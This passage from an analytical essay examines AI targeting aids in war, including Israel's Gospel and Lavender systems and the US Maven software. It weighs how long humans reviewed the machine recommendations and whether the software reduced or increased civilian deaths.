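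The Pentagon could answer many of these questions. Investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April, but by early July military leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Designers of decision support would learn the most from a record of what the approving officer's screen displayed and for how long.

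### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the question of review time more directly. The Israeli military has used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to help identify suspected fighters in large databases. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that software had produced 100 a day, of which the military attacked half. Nobody has explained whether people rejected the other half as unsuitable, which would be evidence of human judgement, or lacked the means to attack it.

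In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The military accepted the lists after a check of a sample found that about 90 percent were correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

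If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that someone is a man would catch only a small share of these errors, because most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men too. Their lives depended on whether they belonged on the list, which the check did not test.

The number of names does not explain the short reviews either. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At four minutes each, they take about 2,470 hours, which 20 officers could complete in less than two weeks. Establishing whether a person belongs to an armed group might take much longer than four minutes. But if the accounts are accurate, the military could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

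The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law and the military's own rules. In its reply, the military did not say how long a typical review took or how many recommendations analysts rejected, so outsiders cannot compare its account with what the officers said.

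Drawing on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues judge that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote without examining the evidence in detail, so it casts doubt on the 20-second figure but does not refute it.

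Their reading would make the software and the reviewers less to blame, but it makes the commanders' choice of threshold more important. Even reviewers with ample time could then only apply that threshold. Whoever set the rules would have decided to accept its error rate, perhaps weeks earlier and without seeing any of the cases.

According to the officers, reviewers could see Lavender's result and some of the material behind it. They could refuse, although superiors wanted more targets and had already approved the lists as a whole. Alternatives also remained, because striking a suspected fighter is less urgent than intercepting an incoming missile. *+972* reported that the military often attacked such people at home, where they were easier to find and their families were also present. A system that preserved the commander's options would have shown other times and places for the same attack,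 with the expected civilian deaths for each. No published evidence shows that Israeli officers had such a comparison.

### Whether AI support reduces civilian harm

Human decision authority protects civilians only if people use it well, and supporters of military AI can point out that people made the decisive mistakes in many such cases, often without any AI. In August 2021, American forces in Afghanistan misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

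Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the strike on Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images of every site on a target list and search public records for each one. Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its checks before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error that one analyst finds may remain there and reappear in a later target list.

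The benefit could be large. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, ten of which have become civilian, and a thorough human check takes an hour. Checking every site would take 1,000 hours, which is too long at the start of a war. If software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it flags about 59 sites, which staff can check in 59 hours. The number of civilian sites on the list then falls from ten to one. Most of the flags are false alarms, but each false alarm only adds an hour of work.

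The danger is that officers may take the absence of a flag on the last site as proof that somebody has checked it, when the software has only failed to find a problem. The experiment with the cadets could not measure this kind of mistake. A display could make it less likely by showing the date of the last human check beside every site, flagged or not.

Evidence from earlier use does not support the claim that AI has already reduced harm. The Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there and reports that harm increased. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, since the military keeps secret which strikes used it, and the pace and rules of the campaign may have changed. Maven was also far less capable then. According to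 Air Force Times, Pentagon data that became public in 2024 put human analysts' accuracy in recognising objects at 84 percent and Maven's at about 60 percent, dropping below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the software did find something people had missed. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected this account and never released the results of a second review. If software gets better at detecting vehicles but not at identifying the people in them, commanders get more targets without knowing who they are.

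The Pentagon could test the new version of Maven on the mistake that prompted it by running the software on the target list as it stood on 27 February 2026, having analysts who had not seen the results check the same sites by hand, and comparing the findings. It would then know how many civilian sites the software found, how many it missed, and how many hours of checking it saved.
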